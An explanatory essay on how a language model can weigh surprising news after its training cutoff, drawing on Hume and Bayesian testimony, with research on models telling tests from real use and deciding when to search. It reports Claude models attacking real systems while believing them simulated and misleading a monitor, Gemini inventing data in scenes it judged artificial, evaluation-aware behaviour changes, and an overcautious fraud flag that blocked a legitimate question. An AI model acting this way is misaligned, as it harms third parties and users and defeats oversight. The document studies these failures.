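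Hume's example of an Indian prince shows the difficulty. The prince had never seen water freeze and refused to believe reports of ice. Hume said that the prince reasoned justly and naturally needed strong testimony. He later added in a footnote that people in a hot country can't be sure what happens to water in a Russian winter, because they have never experienced one. That is sensible, but Earman points out that it undermines Hume's "proof". Every prediction goes beyond the conditions already observed, and if that is a reason for the prince to stay open to ice, it is also a reason to stay open to other exceptions.

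A model reading about events after its cutoff is in a similar position to the prince. Its training text may show that foreign troops almost never captured a president, but that text covers only the years before the cutoff. Price said that a miracle is better called different from experience than contrary to it, and the same is true of news from after a cutoff. But Price went too far in treating such experience as no evidence against the event, since it is a good reason for a low prior, though not for a prior of zero.

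Earman also accuses Hume of counting the same evidence twice. Hume says that even when the testimony outweighs the evidence against an event, we should still subtract the force of that opposing evidence. But the posterior already includes the evidence on both sides. A cautious model could easily make this mistake by giving an event a low prior because it is strange, reaching a posterior of 90% after the report, and then telling the user that the report is doubtful because the event is strange.

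Hume's defenders think Earman attacks a stronger claim than Hume made. Keith Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, stresses that Hume's target was miracles offered as proof of a religion. Hume allowed that testimony might establish other violations of the usual course of nature. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth went dark for eight days in January 1600, he said, philosophers ought to accept it. But he said he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then come back to rule for three years, even if her doctors and the whole court swore to it.

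Much of the second part of Hume's essay is about why witnesses to miracles are unreliable. He claims that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of sufficient good sense, education and learning to rule out delusion. He adds that people love wonders and that believers may deceive others for a good cause. In the notation above, he is arguing that f is large for religious miracles. Earman agrees that f is often large, but thinks one can establish this only by investigating cases, and that Hume barely investigated any.

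The philosopher Peter Millican defends Hume's rule. He emphasises the phrase "of such a kind" and takes Hume to mean the chance that this kind of testimony is false, judged before considering what it reports. Suppose an event has prior probability p, and a witness asked whether it happened is wrong with probability f whatever the true answer. A report of "yes" makes the event more likely than not if p × (1 − f) is greater than (1 − p) × f, which simplifies to p > f. The event therefore has to be more probable beforehand than an error by the witness. This condition is very close to what Hume wrote, and it isn't a tautology.

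On this reading, Hume's rule gives the right answer for the white ball, because 1/1000 is less than 1/10. For ticket 79, though, the same comparison would lead us to reject a report that is 90% likely to be true. I would not call the rule an abject failure, because it works for questions with two possible answers. But it fails when a report could be wrong in many ways, as most news reports could.

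### Strange claims as strong evidence

In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson argued that an extraordinary claim is usually extraordinary evidence, because people seldom make one without good reason to think it true. His *Distrusting Drama* gives the example of someone telling you that your mother has just been in a car accident. An accident that day was very unlikely, but you believe the report at once. Almost nobody would say that falsely, so f is tiny and the ratio is huge.

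Hanson thought it was appropriate to demand extraordinary evidence when people make a certain type of claim too easily, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was appropriate whenever a claim has a very low prior. The odds rule accounts for both considerations, since f and p are separate numbers. Few people would bother to lie about a kettle that boils without a source of energy, but a report of one still shouldn't convince anybody, because the prior is extremely low.

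Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* works out an example about disasters. Large disasters are rarer than small ones, and a speaker has an imperfect signal of how large the next one will be. The speaker benefits both from being accurate and from the attention that a frightening forecast attracts, and also makes random errors. A sensible listener expects a smaller disaster than the speaker forecasts, because the speaker exaggerates to get attention and because a large disaster was less likely to begin with.

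In this model the listener makes the same correction to every claim, whatever its size. Hanson measures disasters on a logarithmic scale, so subtracting a fixed amount means dividing the number of deaths by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, a listener should lower a forecast of 1,000 deaths to 100 and a forecast of a million to 100,000, so the larger claim still leaves the listener much more worried.

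That result assumes that speakers exaggerate by a steady amount. Laplace considered witnesses who want to report the highest possible value. Suppose one number is drawn from an urn of 1,000, and the witness misreports it one time in ten, naming the highest number in half of those cases. If the witness announces the highest number, the probability that it was drawn is less than 2%, and that probability keeps falling as the urn gets bigger. Someone selling a miracle investment is probably more like Laplace's witness than Hanson's forecaster.

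Hanson's argument is therefore weakest where people make false claims of the relevant type easily and often. Examples include jokes on 1 April, posts from accounts that earn money by shocking people, and war propaganda. Suppose a government would announce the capture of a city 95% of the time if its army had taken it, and 60% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio is only about 1.6, which raises a prior of 30% to about 40%. An admission by the same government that it has lost a city is much stronger evidence. It might admit only half of its real losses, but if it would falsely admit a loss only once in every 1,000 cases where it still held the city, the ratio is 500, which raises a prior of 30% to above 99%.

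### Putting numbers on a report

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 500, or odds of 1 to 499, and a careful news agency reports it. For illustration, assume the agency would certainly report the event if it happened, and would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000, which raises the odds to 10,000 to 499, a probability of about 95%.

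Now suppose the only source is a social media account that posts a lot of rumours. It would also certainly mention the event if it happened, but the chance of a false post is 1 in 50. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the posterior odds are 50 to 499, and the posterior probability is about 9%. The rumour has raised the event's probability about 45-fold, but the event is still unlikely. A model could go wrong by believing the rumour or by dismissing it as worthless.

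The table repeats the calculation with the previous section's invented priors for the capture of a president, which were 1 in 4,000 for an average leader and 1 in 80 for a leader with a hostile fleet off his coast.

| Prior | Ratio of 50 | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 1% | 20% | 71% |
| 1 in 500 | 9% | 67% | 95% |
| 1 in 80 | 39% | 93% | 99% |

The same calculation works for Wired's question, which was also a report of Maduro's capture. Suppose that one in 100 questions would mention such a capture on the morning after a real one, and that one in 200,000 would mention it on any other morning, because the user is confused or is testing the chatbot. These guesses give a ratio of 2,000. Even with the prior for an average leader, the posterior is about 33%, which is far too high for the chatbot to say "That didn't happen", though not high enough to confirm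 the capture.

The least certain number in these calculations is f. A model rarely knows how often a source would make a particular false claim, so it has to estimate f from a comparison class, much as it does for the prior. Earman shows how much the choice of class can matter. People who are eager to promote their religion may often report miracles that didn't happen. But some believers think that faith shouldn't rest on miracles and work hard to expose false ones, so f should be much smaller for their reports. Two people who choose different classes can both follow the rules of probability and still disagree. When a model can't decide between classes, it can work out the posterior with each. If one gives 9% and the other 95%, the model needs to find out which kind of person is making the report.

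### When an odd claim counts against its source

So far the model has known how reliable its source is. Often it doesn't, and then a report is evidence about the source as well as the event. You would probably believe a stranger who told you that it rained this morning, but if he told you that the king of Norway had moved into his garage, you would mostly take it as evidence that he is unreliable.

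A simple example has only two types of source. A reliable source always answers yes-or-no questions correctly. A random source says "yes" half the time, whatever the truth. A model meets an unknown source, gives it an 80% chance of being reliable, and asks whether an event with a prior of 1 in 500 has happened. The source says "yes". There are three ways this could come about:

- The source is reliable and the event happened: 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0016.
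- The source is random and the event happened: 0.2 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.0002.
- The source is random and the event didn't happen: 0.2 × 0.998 × 0.5 = 0.0998.

These add up to 0.1016. The event happened in 0.0018 of that total, so its posterior probability is about 1.8%. The source is reliable in 0.0016 of it, so the model's trust in the source should fall from 80% to about 1.6%. The results are very different for less surprising events.

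| Prior of the event | Posterior of the event | Trust in the source afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 1 in 500 | 1.8% | 1.6% |

A surprising claim lowers the model's trust in the source, while an ordinary one leaves it unchanged. The lower trust also applies to the source's other claims. After the source answers "yes" to the question with a 10% prior, the model's trust in it is 44%. If the source then answers "yes" to a separate question with a 50% prior, the model's estimate for that question should rise to only 72%, instead of the 90% it would have reached without the first answer.

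If other evidence confirms the odd claim, the model should reverse its loss of trust in the source. A random source would have said "yes" to a real event only half the time, so trust rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, which is higher than the initial 80%. If the event proves false, the source must be random, because in this example a reliable source never makes a mistake.

A surprising report barely lowers the model's trust in a well-known source. If the model begins 99.99% sure that a source is reliable, the same "yes" to the 1-in-500 question leaves its trust at nearly 98%, and the posterior probability of the event is also nearly 98%. So the model would be wrong to conclude from a shocking story that a newspaper with a long and good record must have been hacked. A model that reasons this way about every outlet can keep any outdated belief indefinitely, because it treats each new accurate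 report as another reason to distrust the source.

The table exaggerates the effect, because random sources in the real world don't say "yes" to half of all strange questions. In general, a claim lowers trust in its source if unreliable sources make it more often than reliable ones do. Many odd claims don't meet this condition. A report of a drainage scandal in a small town may be unusual, but cranks don't tend to invent such stories, so it shouldn't make a source look worse.

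*Distrusting Drama* lists reasons why a dramatic claim might count against the person who makes it. The speaker may gain from it, as a stockbroker does from a tip, or may have misperceived something, as people who report alien abductions probably have. The speaker may also have analysed the evidence carelessly or be too fond of their own vague theory. Hanson also describes what would remove each doubt. For instance, someone with nothing to gain deserves more belief, and so does an accident investigator with a long record of careful work on similar claims. Hanson applied the argument to his friend Yudkowsky too. He didn't fully accept Yudkowsky's predictions about how fast artificial intelligence would improve, and admitted that this meant distrusting something about Yudkowsky's reasoning.

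### Trust by default or trust for a reason

The 80% at the start of that example had no justification. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener may start out trusting a stranger without evidence.

Hume wrote that we believe witnesses because we have usually found that what they say matches the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that a listener may rely on both tendencies until something seems wrong. Price took a position between them. He thought that a regard for truth is part of human nature, and that one conversation with a man may convince us of his honesty before we have checked anything he has said.

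In the 1990s C. A. J. Coady defended a view like Reid's. He argued that an individual's own experience can't justify their trust in testimony, because nobody has personally checked more than a tiny part of what other people have told them. If Hume means the experience of mankind, the argument is circular, because we know about most of that experience from testimony. Earman raises the same problem for Hume's claim that no one has ever seen a dead man return to life, since Hume can have learned this only from others. Elizabeth Fricker replied to the defenders of default trust that a listener need only judge the particular speaker, not justify testimony as a whole, and that a listener who doesn't watch for signs of dishonesty or incompetence is gullible.

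Coady's point applies especially strongly to a language model. Hume weighed a person's own experience against what other people say. Nearly everything in a model's training text is what other people said, apart from some material such as the results of computer programs. When a model rejects a report because it conflicts with what it knows, it is therefore choosing older testimony over newer testimony, rather than its own experience over testimony. That may be reasonable, since the older testimony is often more plentiful and people have had longer to correct it.

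In the two-type example, suppose a trusting model begins with 80% trust in an unknown source and a demanding model begins with 20%. If the source says "yes" to a question with a 50% prior, the trusting model reaches 90% and the demanding one 60%. For an event with a prior of 1 in 500, they reach 1.8% and 0.3%, so neither believes it. Default trust therefore matters a lot for everyday statements but little for astonishing ones from unknown sources, for which Reid and Coady would also want further grounds. It seems reasonable for a model to take a user's word about her job or her train, but to look for positive reasons to believe her when she reports that a government has fallen.

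Finding such reasons is harder for a reader than for a listener. Fricker's listener can watch a speaker's face, ask a question and notice hesitation, and Price relied partly on how a man told his story. A model usually has only the text. Fluent, detailed writing used to be some evidence that the writer had taken care, but anyone can now produce it in seconds with a language model. A model can better judge a report by what the writer would lose by being wrong and by whether the text contains details somebody could check.

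The name at the top of an article is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can type it. Suppose a user pastes in an article that appears to come from the careful news agency in the earlier example, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making this particular false report. Suppose also that the chance that somebody would forge such an article if the event hadn't happened is 1 in 1,000. The total chance of a false report is then 11 in 10,000, and the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 900. With a prior of 1 in 500, the posterior drops from 95% to about 65%. A more careful agency would hardly raise the posterior, since nearly all the risk of a false report comes from forgery.

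Hume considered a similar problem in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. Some writers argued that testimony loses force each time one person passes it to another. In 1699, John Craig used an estimate of this loss to calculate a date for the Second Coming, assuming that Christ would return before the evidence for the Gospels ran out. Hume answered that printers and copyists are all much alike and mostly faithful, so a long chain of them does little harm. The same is true of a news story that a thousand websites have copied word for word. The bigger concern is that someone in the chain could have invented the story. If a model opens the article on the agency's own website, it removes most of the risk that the user or somebody before her forged it, and can then trust the report nearly as much as the agency's record warrants.

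## Deciding whether the report is fiction or a test

Many people who give a language model an invented news article do so for reasons other than deceiving readers, such as writing a thriller, exploring what would happen if a government fell, or testing how the model responds. So a model that reads about a president's capture has to consider that the report may be true, forged to deceive readers, or invented for one of these other reasons.

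### Three explanations for one text

Suppose a user pastes in an article about the capture and asks for a summary. The capture has a prior of 1 in 500. Suppose also that 2% of conversations contain invented material and that the other 98% are sincere. In a sincere conversation, the user has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing up the capture if it happened. If it didn't, she has a 1 in 200,000 chance of bringing it up anyway, because she has fallen for a hoax or a mistake. Of the conversations with invented material, 1 in 5,000 is about this capture. All these figures are guesses. They give three ways for the article to turn up:

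- The user is sincere and the capture happened: 0.98 × 1/500 × 1/100, or 196 in 10 million.
- The user is sincere and the capture didn't happen: 0.98 × 499/500 × 1/200,000, or 49 in 10 million.
- Somebody invented the article for a story, a hypothetical or a test: 0.02 × 1/5,000, or 40 in 10 million.

These add up to 285, so the probability is 69% that the report is true, 17% that it is false, and 14% that it is invented material. A model that left out the third line would have given the capture a probability of 196/245, or 80%.

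Fiction is not evidence for or against the events it describes. If the article is fiction, the probability of the capture returns to its prior of 1 in 500, not to zero. The difference is small here, but it is large for more likely events. If a novelist writes that a president lost an election he had a 50% chance of losing, the probability that the president lost is still 50%.

A test can also use true reports. Wired's journalists were testing chatbots when they asked about Maduro, and the raid had happened. Real news is useful for testing how a model handles recent events. A model therefore needs evidence that an event didn't happen, beyond any evidence that it is being tested, before concluding that the report is false.

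### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024. In Karpathy's account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he told the model that it was 2025, and it rejected this and kept producing reasons why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke.

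Karpathy showed the model articles and images from 2025, and it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were fakes, listed the "dead giveaways", and cited tiny details in the thumbnails of a Google image search as signs of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the internet and accepted that he had been right.

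Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. That would explain why it started with the wrong year, but not why his evidence made so little difference. The model's explanation, an elaborate joke, could account for anything he showed it. That explanation should still become less likely as the evidence accumulates, because most jokers would give up. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a joke. Each time the model objects, a sincere user finds another piece of evidence 90% of the time, while a joker fakes one 50% of the time. Every new item then divides the odds of a joke by 1.8. After ten items, the odds are about 3.6 to 1 against a joke. A good image generator may make each further fake easier, so the odds should still fall, but more slowly.

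An earlier version had made a similar mistake. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that the model wrote in its reasoning that the dates in some files were "far in the future" and that the user's computer clock was probably wrong. When the user asked about this, the model apologised for its error and then wrote that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

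Access to search doesn't always stop a model from treating real news as fiction or a test. In February 2026, a user read the reasoning that Gemini 3 wrote before answering ordinary questions about the news. The model mistook search results from real news sites for satire or an alternate history, and it treated the current date in its instructions as further evidence of a test. It still gave a reasonable answer nearly every time.

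These are a few users' observations, and people write about conversations like these because they are odd, so we can't tell from them how often the mistake happens. A good answer is also weak evidence that the model believed the report, because a model can summarise an article equally well whether it thinks the events are real or imaginary. If a user asks whether to cancel a trip because of those events, the model's unstated assumption could change its advice.

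### Why a late date is no sign of a test

Gemini's reasoning was roughly that the text was probably artificial because it was dated later than anything in its training data. But almost every real conversation takes place after the model's cutoff, usually by many months, as the release dates given earlier show. The chance of seeing such a date in a real conversation is therefore close to 100%, and the chance in a test can't be much higher.

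A date after the model's training cutoff may even be slight evidence that a report is real. Suppose 99% of sincere conversations show such a date, but only 70% of those with invented material do, because some stories and test scenarios use earlier dates. In the example of the captured president, the date would then lower the probability that the material is invented from 14% to about 10%.

The same is true of anything else that normally changes as time passes. A model should expect to read about ministers it has never heard of and new versions of familiar products, including newer language models. It should also expect some shocking news, as the earlier example of a thousand possible surprises showed.

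The low prior of a particular shocking event does make invention relatively more likely, but the 1/500 in the first line of the calculation already accounts for this. A model that discounts the report again because it sounds like fiction counts the strangeness twice, which is the error Earman found in Hume.

A model can understandably mistake a real report for fiction because of its date. Its training data contains few real documents written after the cutoff, and most of the texts it has seen with later dates are science fiction, forecasts and misprints. Assuming that a text with a late date isn't real works well on the training data but stops working as soon as people start using the model.

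### How often models mistake real use for a test

Researchers have measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations, though not specifically when the conversations contain surprising news. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, some from real ChatGPT conversations and some from evaluations, and asked it which kind each was. It classified 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations, and correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the evaluations, depending on the type.

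This makes the verdict "evaluation" about 18 times as likely for a real evaluation as for an ordinary conversation. This likelihood ratio is useful, but the probability that a conversation with that verdict is a real evaluation also depends on how common evaluations are.

| Share of conversations that are tests | Chance of a test after the verdict "evaluation" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
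| 1 in 2 | 95% |

Tests are probably a very small share of a popular chatbot's conversations, so most conversations that look like tests are real. Williams and colleagues found that the real conversations mistaken for tests came largely from people casually trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

GPT-5.2 rarely raised the possibility of a test on its own. In only 0.018% of real conversations did its reasoning conclude that somebody was evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. On two groups of alignment tests, the figures were 1.2% and 26.8%. Gemini 3 seems to have been much more suspicious, judging by users' accounts, but nobody has published a comparable figure.

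The results for coding work are less reassuring. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge coding sessions based on ones that programmers had published, with 0 meaning ordinary use and 1 meaning a test. The average score was about 0.5, so the models called these sessions tests roughly half the time. The researchers acknowledge that asking the question may have raised the scores.

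For that reason, Li and colleagues rely mainly on the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The twelve models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's range the newest model did best. A model can do well on this measure and still mistake far too many real conversations for tests, because it can give real conversations high scores and tests even higher ones.

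All six models rated sessions with Claude as more like real use than sessions with GPT or Gemini models, and Li and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the style of the assistant's replies. A model that looks back over a conversation for signs of a test may therefore be reacting partly to the style of its own replies rather than to anything the user did.

### Better clues

A good clue that a report is invented appears much more often in invented material than in real use. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning behind GPT-5.2's verdicts and found that the model relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Two of the questions that Li and colleagues put to their models go beyond format. They asked whether the person seems to know already what a good answer would look like, and whether a subtly wrong answer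 would harm anyone in the real world.

Careful writing is weaker evidence of a test than models seem to assume. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) paired programming questions with paragraphs that imitated either AI researchers, with technical vocabulary, long sentences and citations, or ordinary users. The researcher style made the models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to say they were being evaluated. Even with a system prompt stating that they were serving real users, models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time.

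Baek and colleagues treat these answers as a sign that the models didn't believe the system prompt. The models were right not to, since GPT-5 had written the paragraphs for an experiment, so the results don't show how often models misjudge real people. But they suggest that an epidemiologist who pastes in a careful, well-referenced account of a new outbreak could look more like a tester to a model than somebody who passes on a rumour about it.

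A news article is more likely to be invented if it cites an organisation that the model doesn't recognise but would probably know if it were real. Suppose an article cites a supposedly ninety-year-old national newspaper that the model has never heard of. If the model knows 99% of such newspapers, and half of all invented articles cite invented ones, an unfamiliar newspaper is about 50 times as likely in an invented article as in a real one. An unfamiliar company that supposedly opened last month isn't evidence of invention, because the model wouldn't know it even if it were real.

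Contradictions within the material can also suggest that it was invented. A model can work out that 14 March 2027 is a Sunday without knowing about any events that year, so it can tell that an article dated Tuesday 14 March 2027 contains a mistake. One such slip proves little, since real newspapers make them. If the same text also has a minister resigning before she takes office and a city in the wrong country, it is much more likely to be invented. But contradictions don't show why someone invented the text, since hoaxers make them as easily as novelists.

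A plot that is too tidy can also be a clue, because real emergencies usually involve unresolved details and people who could be phoned. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post, uses a well-known test scenario in which a model learns from a company's emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The chief executive is on a flight and nobody else can intervene. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that so many convenient details were typical of a puzzle.

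The clearest sign of fiction is that someone says it is fiction. People who want help with a novel usually mention the novel, and people asking a hypothetical question usually begin with "suppose" or "what if". If nobody has said anything like that, this is some evidence against fiction but not against a test, because testers often hide what they are doing.

### Where the suspicion might come from

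Nobody has shown why some models so readily conclude that they are being tested. One hypothesis is that the tendency comes from training on artificial tasks. After a model has learned from text, developers train it on huge numbers of made-up problems and reward good results. Nearly everything it sees at this stage is an exercise, and it may score better if it looks for what the exercise rewards. It might then treat ordinary use as an exercise too. Baek and colleagues found that versions of models trained to reason at length before answering detected evaluations 9 to 31 percentage points more often than versions that answer directly. This fits the hypothesis, but longer reasoning may also just help a model pick up more clues.

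The suspicion could also be a side effect of security training. Developers train models to resist instructions that attackers hide in web pages and documents. A model might overgeneralize from this and distrust a document's facts as well as its commands. That would fit how Gemini 3 treated Karpathy's articles, but one conversation isn't enough to tell this explanation from the others.

Baek and colleagues propose that models try to please researchers and so look for signs that one is present. When they trained models to be more sycophantic, meaning more eager to give people what they seem to want, the models became more sensitive to signs of an evaluation. This supports a link between sycophancy and suspicion, but it doesn't show that sycophancy caused the suspicion in products people use. Researchers could test all these ideas directly by saving copies of a model at many points during training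 and asking each copy about the same real news articles. If artificial tasks cause the suspicion, it should rise while the model trains on them.

### Acting as if the situation is real

Often the clues don't settle whether a situation is real, and the model still has to act. A sensible default is to treat the people and consequences as real. Let q be the probability that the situation is invented. If treating a real situation as fiction is 100 times as bad as treating fiction as real, the model should act as if the situation is real whenever q is below 100/101, or about 99%. At q = 90%, the expected harm of assuming fiction is 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for assuming reality.

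In September 2026, Anthropic reported four serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models had good reason to trust the source of this false report, so believing it at first was reasonable. But Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model kept saying that they were in a simulation despite a good deal of evidence against it. The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped its attack. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise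 allowed it to attack.

In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe they were attacking simulated targets. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence one piece at a time, they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy in the incident had been. With clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more often that it might be doing real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated reasoning also led a monitoring program to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack.

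The company has trouble checking whether newer models have improved. When it rebuilt the situation as an exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Before each harmful action, the newer models said that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Any safe test of whether a model will mistake reality for a simulation has to be a simulation, so a model that correctly recognizes the test can look the same as one that habitually assumes nothing is real.

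Even a model that correctly detects an artificial scene may not know what the scene is for. Google DeepMind had another model read Gemini's full reasoning in three sets of test scenarios. In one scenario, a clinic needed complete patient records for an audit, and Gemini had to choose between inventing the missing data and letting the clinic fail. When Gemini had clearly recognised that a scene was artificial, it acted unethically almost as often as it did overall. It behaved better when it thought the scene was a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought the scene was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

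In one run, the model wrote, "Or I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". A model that reasoned like this about a real news article would give its user made-up facts. Google DeepMind says it found an association but has no direct evidence that the belief caused the behaviour. It also grants that inventing things would be harmless if the scene really were a game. But so much depends on the model's guess about the purpose that "this is probably artificial" is a poor reason to relax its standards.

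Most testers also want the model to act normally, because they are trying to learn what it will do in real use. A model that changes its behaviour when it suspects it is being tested spoils the result. Tests are also becoming harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues simulated the tools that a coding model uses, such as files and network services, then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. With their best simulator, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. In a test like that, a model can't do better than behave as it would for a real user.

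The default has drawbacks when the text is fiction. A novelist who wants a tense scene about a coup may get a warning that no reliable source confirms it, or a list of emergency numbers. If this happens in every chapter, she will switch to another program. The harm is usually small and easy to undo, because she can explain that she is writing a novel and the model can carry on. If the model treats a frightened person's real emergency as fiction, the person might not correct it in time.

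Somebody could try to exploit a model's default of treating consequences as real by inventing an emergency that seems to demand drastic action. But the model can follow that default without believing the report. In the example of the captured president, the report had a 31% chance of being false or invented, and a model that takes consequences seriously also has to weigh the harm of acting on a false report. If an email says that a bank is collapsing and the model must move a customer's savings within ten minutes, a model that treats the savings as real has a good reason to leave them where they are until somebody has checked.

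## Deciding to search and using what is found

A chatbot usually checks a report by searching the web. The company supplies a search tool, the model or a program that handles the request first decides whether to use it, and the results are added to the model's context. The chatbot can fail by not searching or by retrieving the wrong page.

### When a search is worth its cost

A search costs money and makes the user wait. It is worth doing when the answer depends on something that may have happened after the model's cutoff and the result could change what the model says or does. A user who wants a news article translated into Spanish should get the same translation whether or not the article is true, so the model needn't check it first. But if she asks whether to cancel her holiday because of the article, the model should search to check whether it is true.

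Searching can be worthwhile even when the event is unlikely. Suppose a false denial is 200 times as bad as having to run a search, and a search would reveal 90% of real events. If the model would otherwise deny the event, searching prevents an expected harm of p × 0.9 × 200, where p is the probability that the event happened and running a search counts as a harm of 1. Searching is therefore worthwhile whenever p is above 1 in 180, so a model that is 99% sure the event didn't happen should still search.

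In the earlier example, the prior probability that an average president had been captured was 1 in 4,000, which is too low to justify looking up every president before each conversation. But when a user asked why troops had captured a particular president, the probability rose to 33%, making the benefit of a search about 60 times the effort it takes.

A model's certainty that an event didn't happen is a bad reason to skip a search, because that certainty comes from training data that would be the same whether or not the event happened. ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2024, so its memory of Maduro in office was as strong on 4 January 2026 as on 2 January, although the facts had changed in between. A model that searches only when it is unsure will never check its most confident mistakes. A strong memory is a good reason not to search for who won the 2020 US election, but not for who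 is president now. The older Claude model that Willison described was right about the 2020 election, but wrong about the current president unless its system prompt included a line about it.

Searching makes some answers worse. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as how many eggs tigers lay. With a search tool, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, and for questions with a false premise it fell from 69.6% to 60.7%.

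One likely reason is that people write much more about what is known than about what isn't. Models declined unanswerable questions only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant pages a search returned seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when all of them suggested the question couldn't be answered. The two cases involved different questions, so the pages may not explain the whole gap. As one model, o4-mini, searched more, it got steadily worse at declining, and its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches.

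A model still has to search when the news is recent, because its memory can't contain the answer. But it should treat "this didn't happen" as a possible result of the search, and stop once further pages are unlikely to change its answer.

### Why ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't check

Wired blamed old training data for the wrong answers about Maduro and called them "expected behavior". The Tow Center disagreed in CJR. When it repeated Wired's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so if old training data had been the obstacle, ChatGPT should have failed again. The Tow Center therefore inferred that the decision to search had gone wrong the first time.

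Chatbots don't search the web for every question, because searching is slow and expensive. Automated routing systems decide whether to search based on a question's wording and context. Companies don't disclose how these systems work, and CJR says the systems probably change constantly. A router might wrongly classify a question as answerable from the model's training data.

OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what the user asks. The Tow Center therefore calls ChatGPT's failure to search on a straightforward question about current events "a product defect". Wired advised users to remember that chatbots are likely to be out of date, but the Tow Center objects that users can't see or control the signals that determine whether a chatbot searches.

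A single repeat of the question is weak evidence about a hidden system. There was also far more coverage of the raid by 5 January, which may have made the question easier to recognise as news. Searching wasn't always enough either. In Republic World's test that day, ChatGPT drew on news of the capture and still doubted it. But the Tow Center's main point holds, because Wired was right that such failures are predictable, and a company that sells a product as up to date is responsible for them.

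Perplexity's spokesman blamed the question's "likely fraud" flag, but he doesn't seem to have said whether the claim itself or something else in the request triggered it. If the claim did, the rule was backwards, because someone who asks about an astonishing event has either picked up a false belief or heard important news, and a search would help in both cases.

Products differ greatly in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four models. For the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, they had another model grade the answers it gave with search on and with search off, scoring factual accuracy out of five.

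| Model | Prompts it searched for | Score with search off | Score with search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Claude's searches made its answers slightly more complete but slightly less accurate. The table shows that companies haven't settled on when a search is needed. It doesn't show which model searches best for news, because the prompts weren't chosen to be about news.

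Standing instructions explain part of the difference in how often models search. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 of the prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's. The lower count is still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's, so most of the difference between the two comes from the models themselves.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions based on news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believe was after the cutoffs of the models they tested. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions.

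Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, and it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. For 90 of the 152 news questions it didn't search for, it chose "not enough information", although a search could have supplied the information. Its instructions discouraged searching except for current or obscure facts, an instruction GPT-5 mini never received because of a mistake in the test program. Even so, Mistral's answers suggest that a model can detect that it lacks information and still not search for it.

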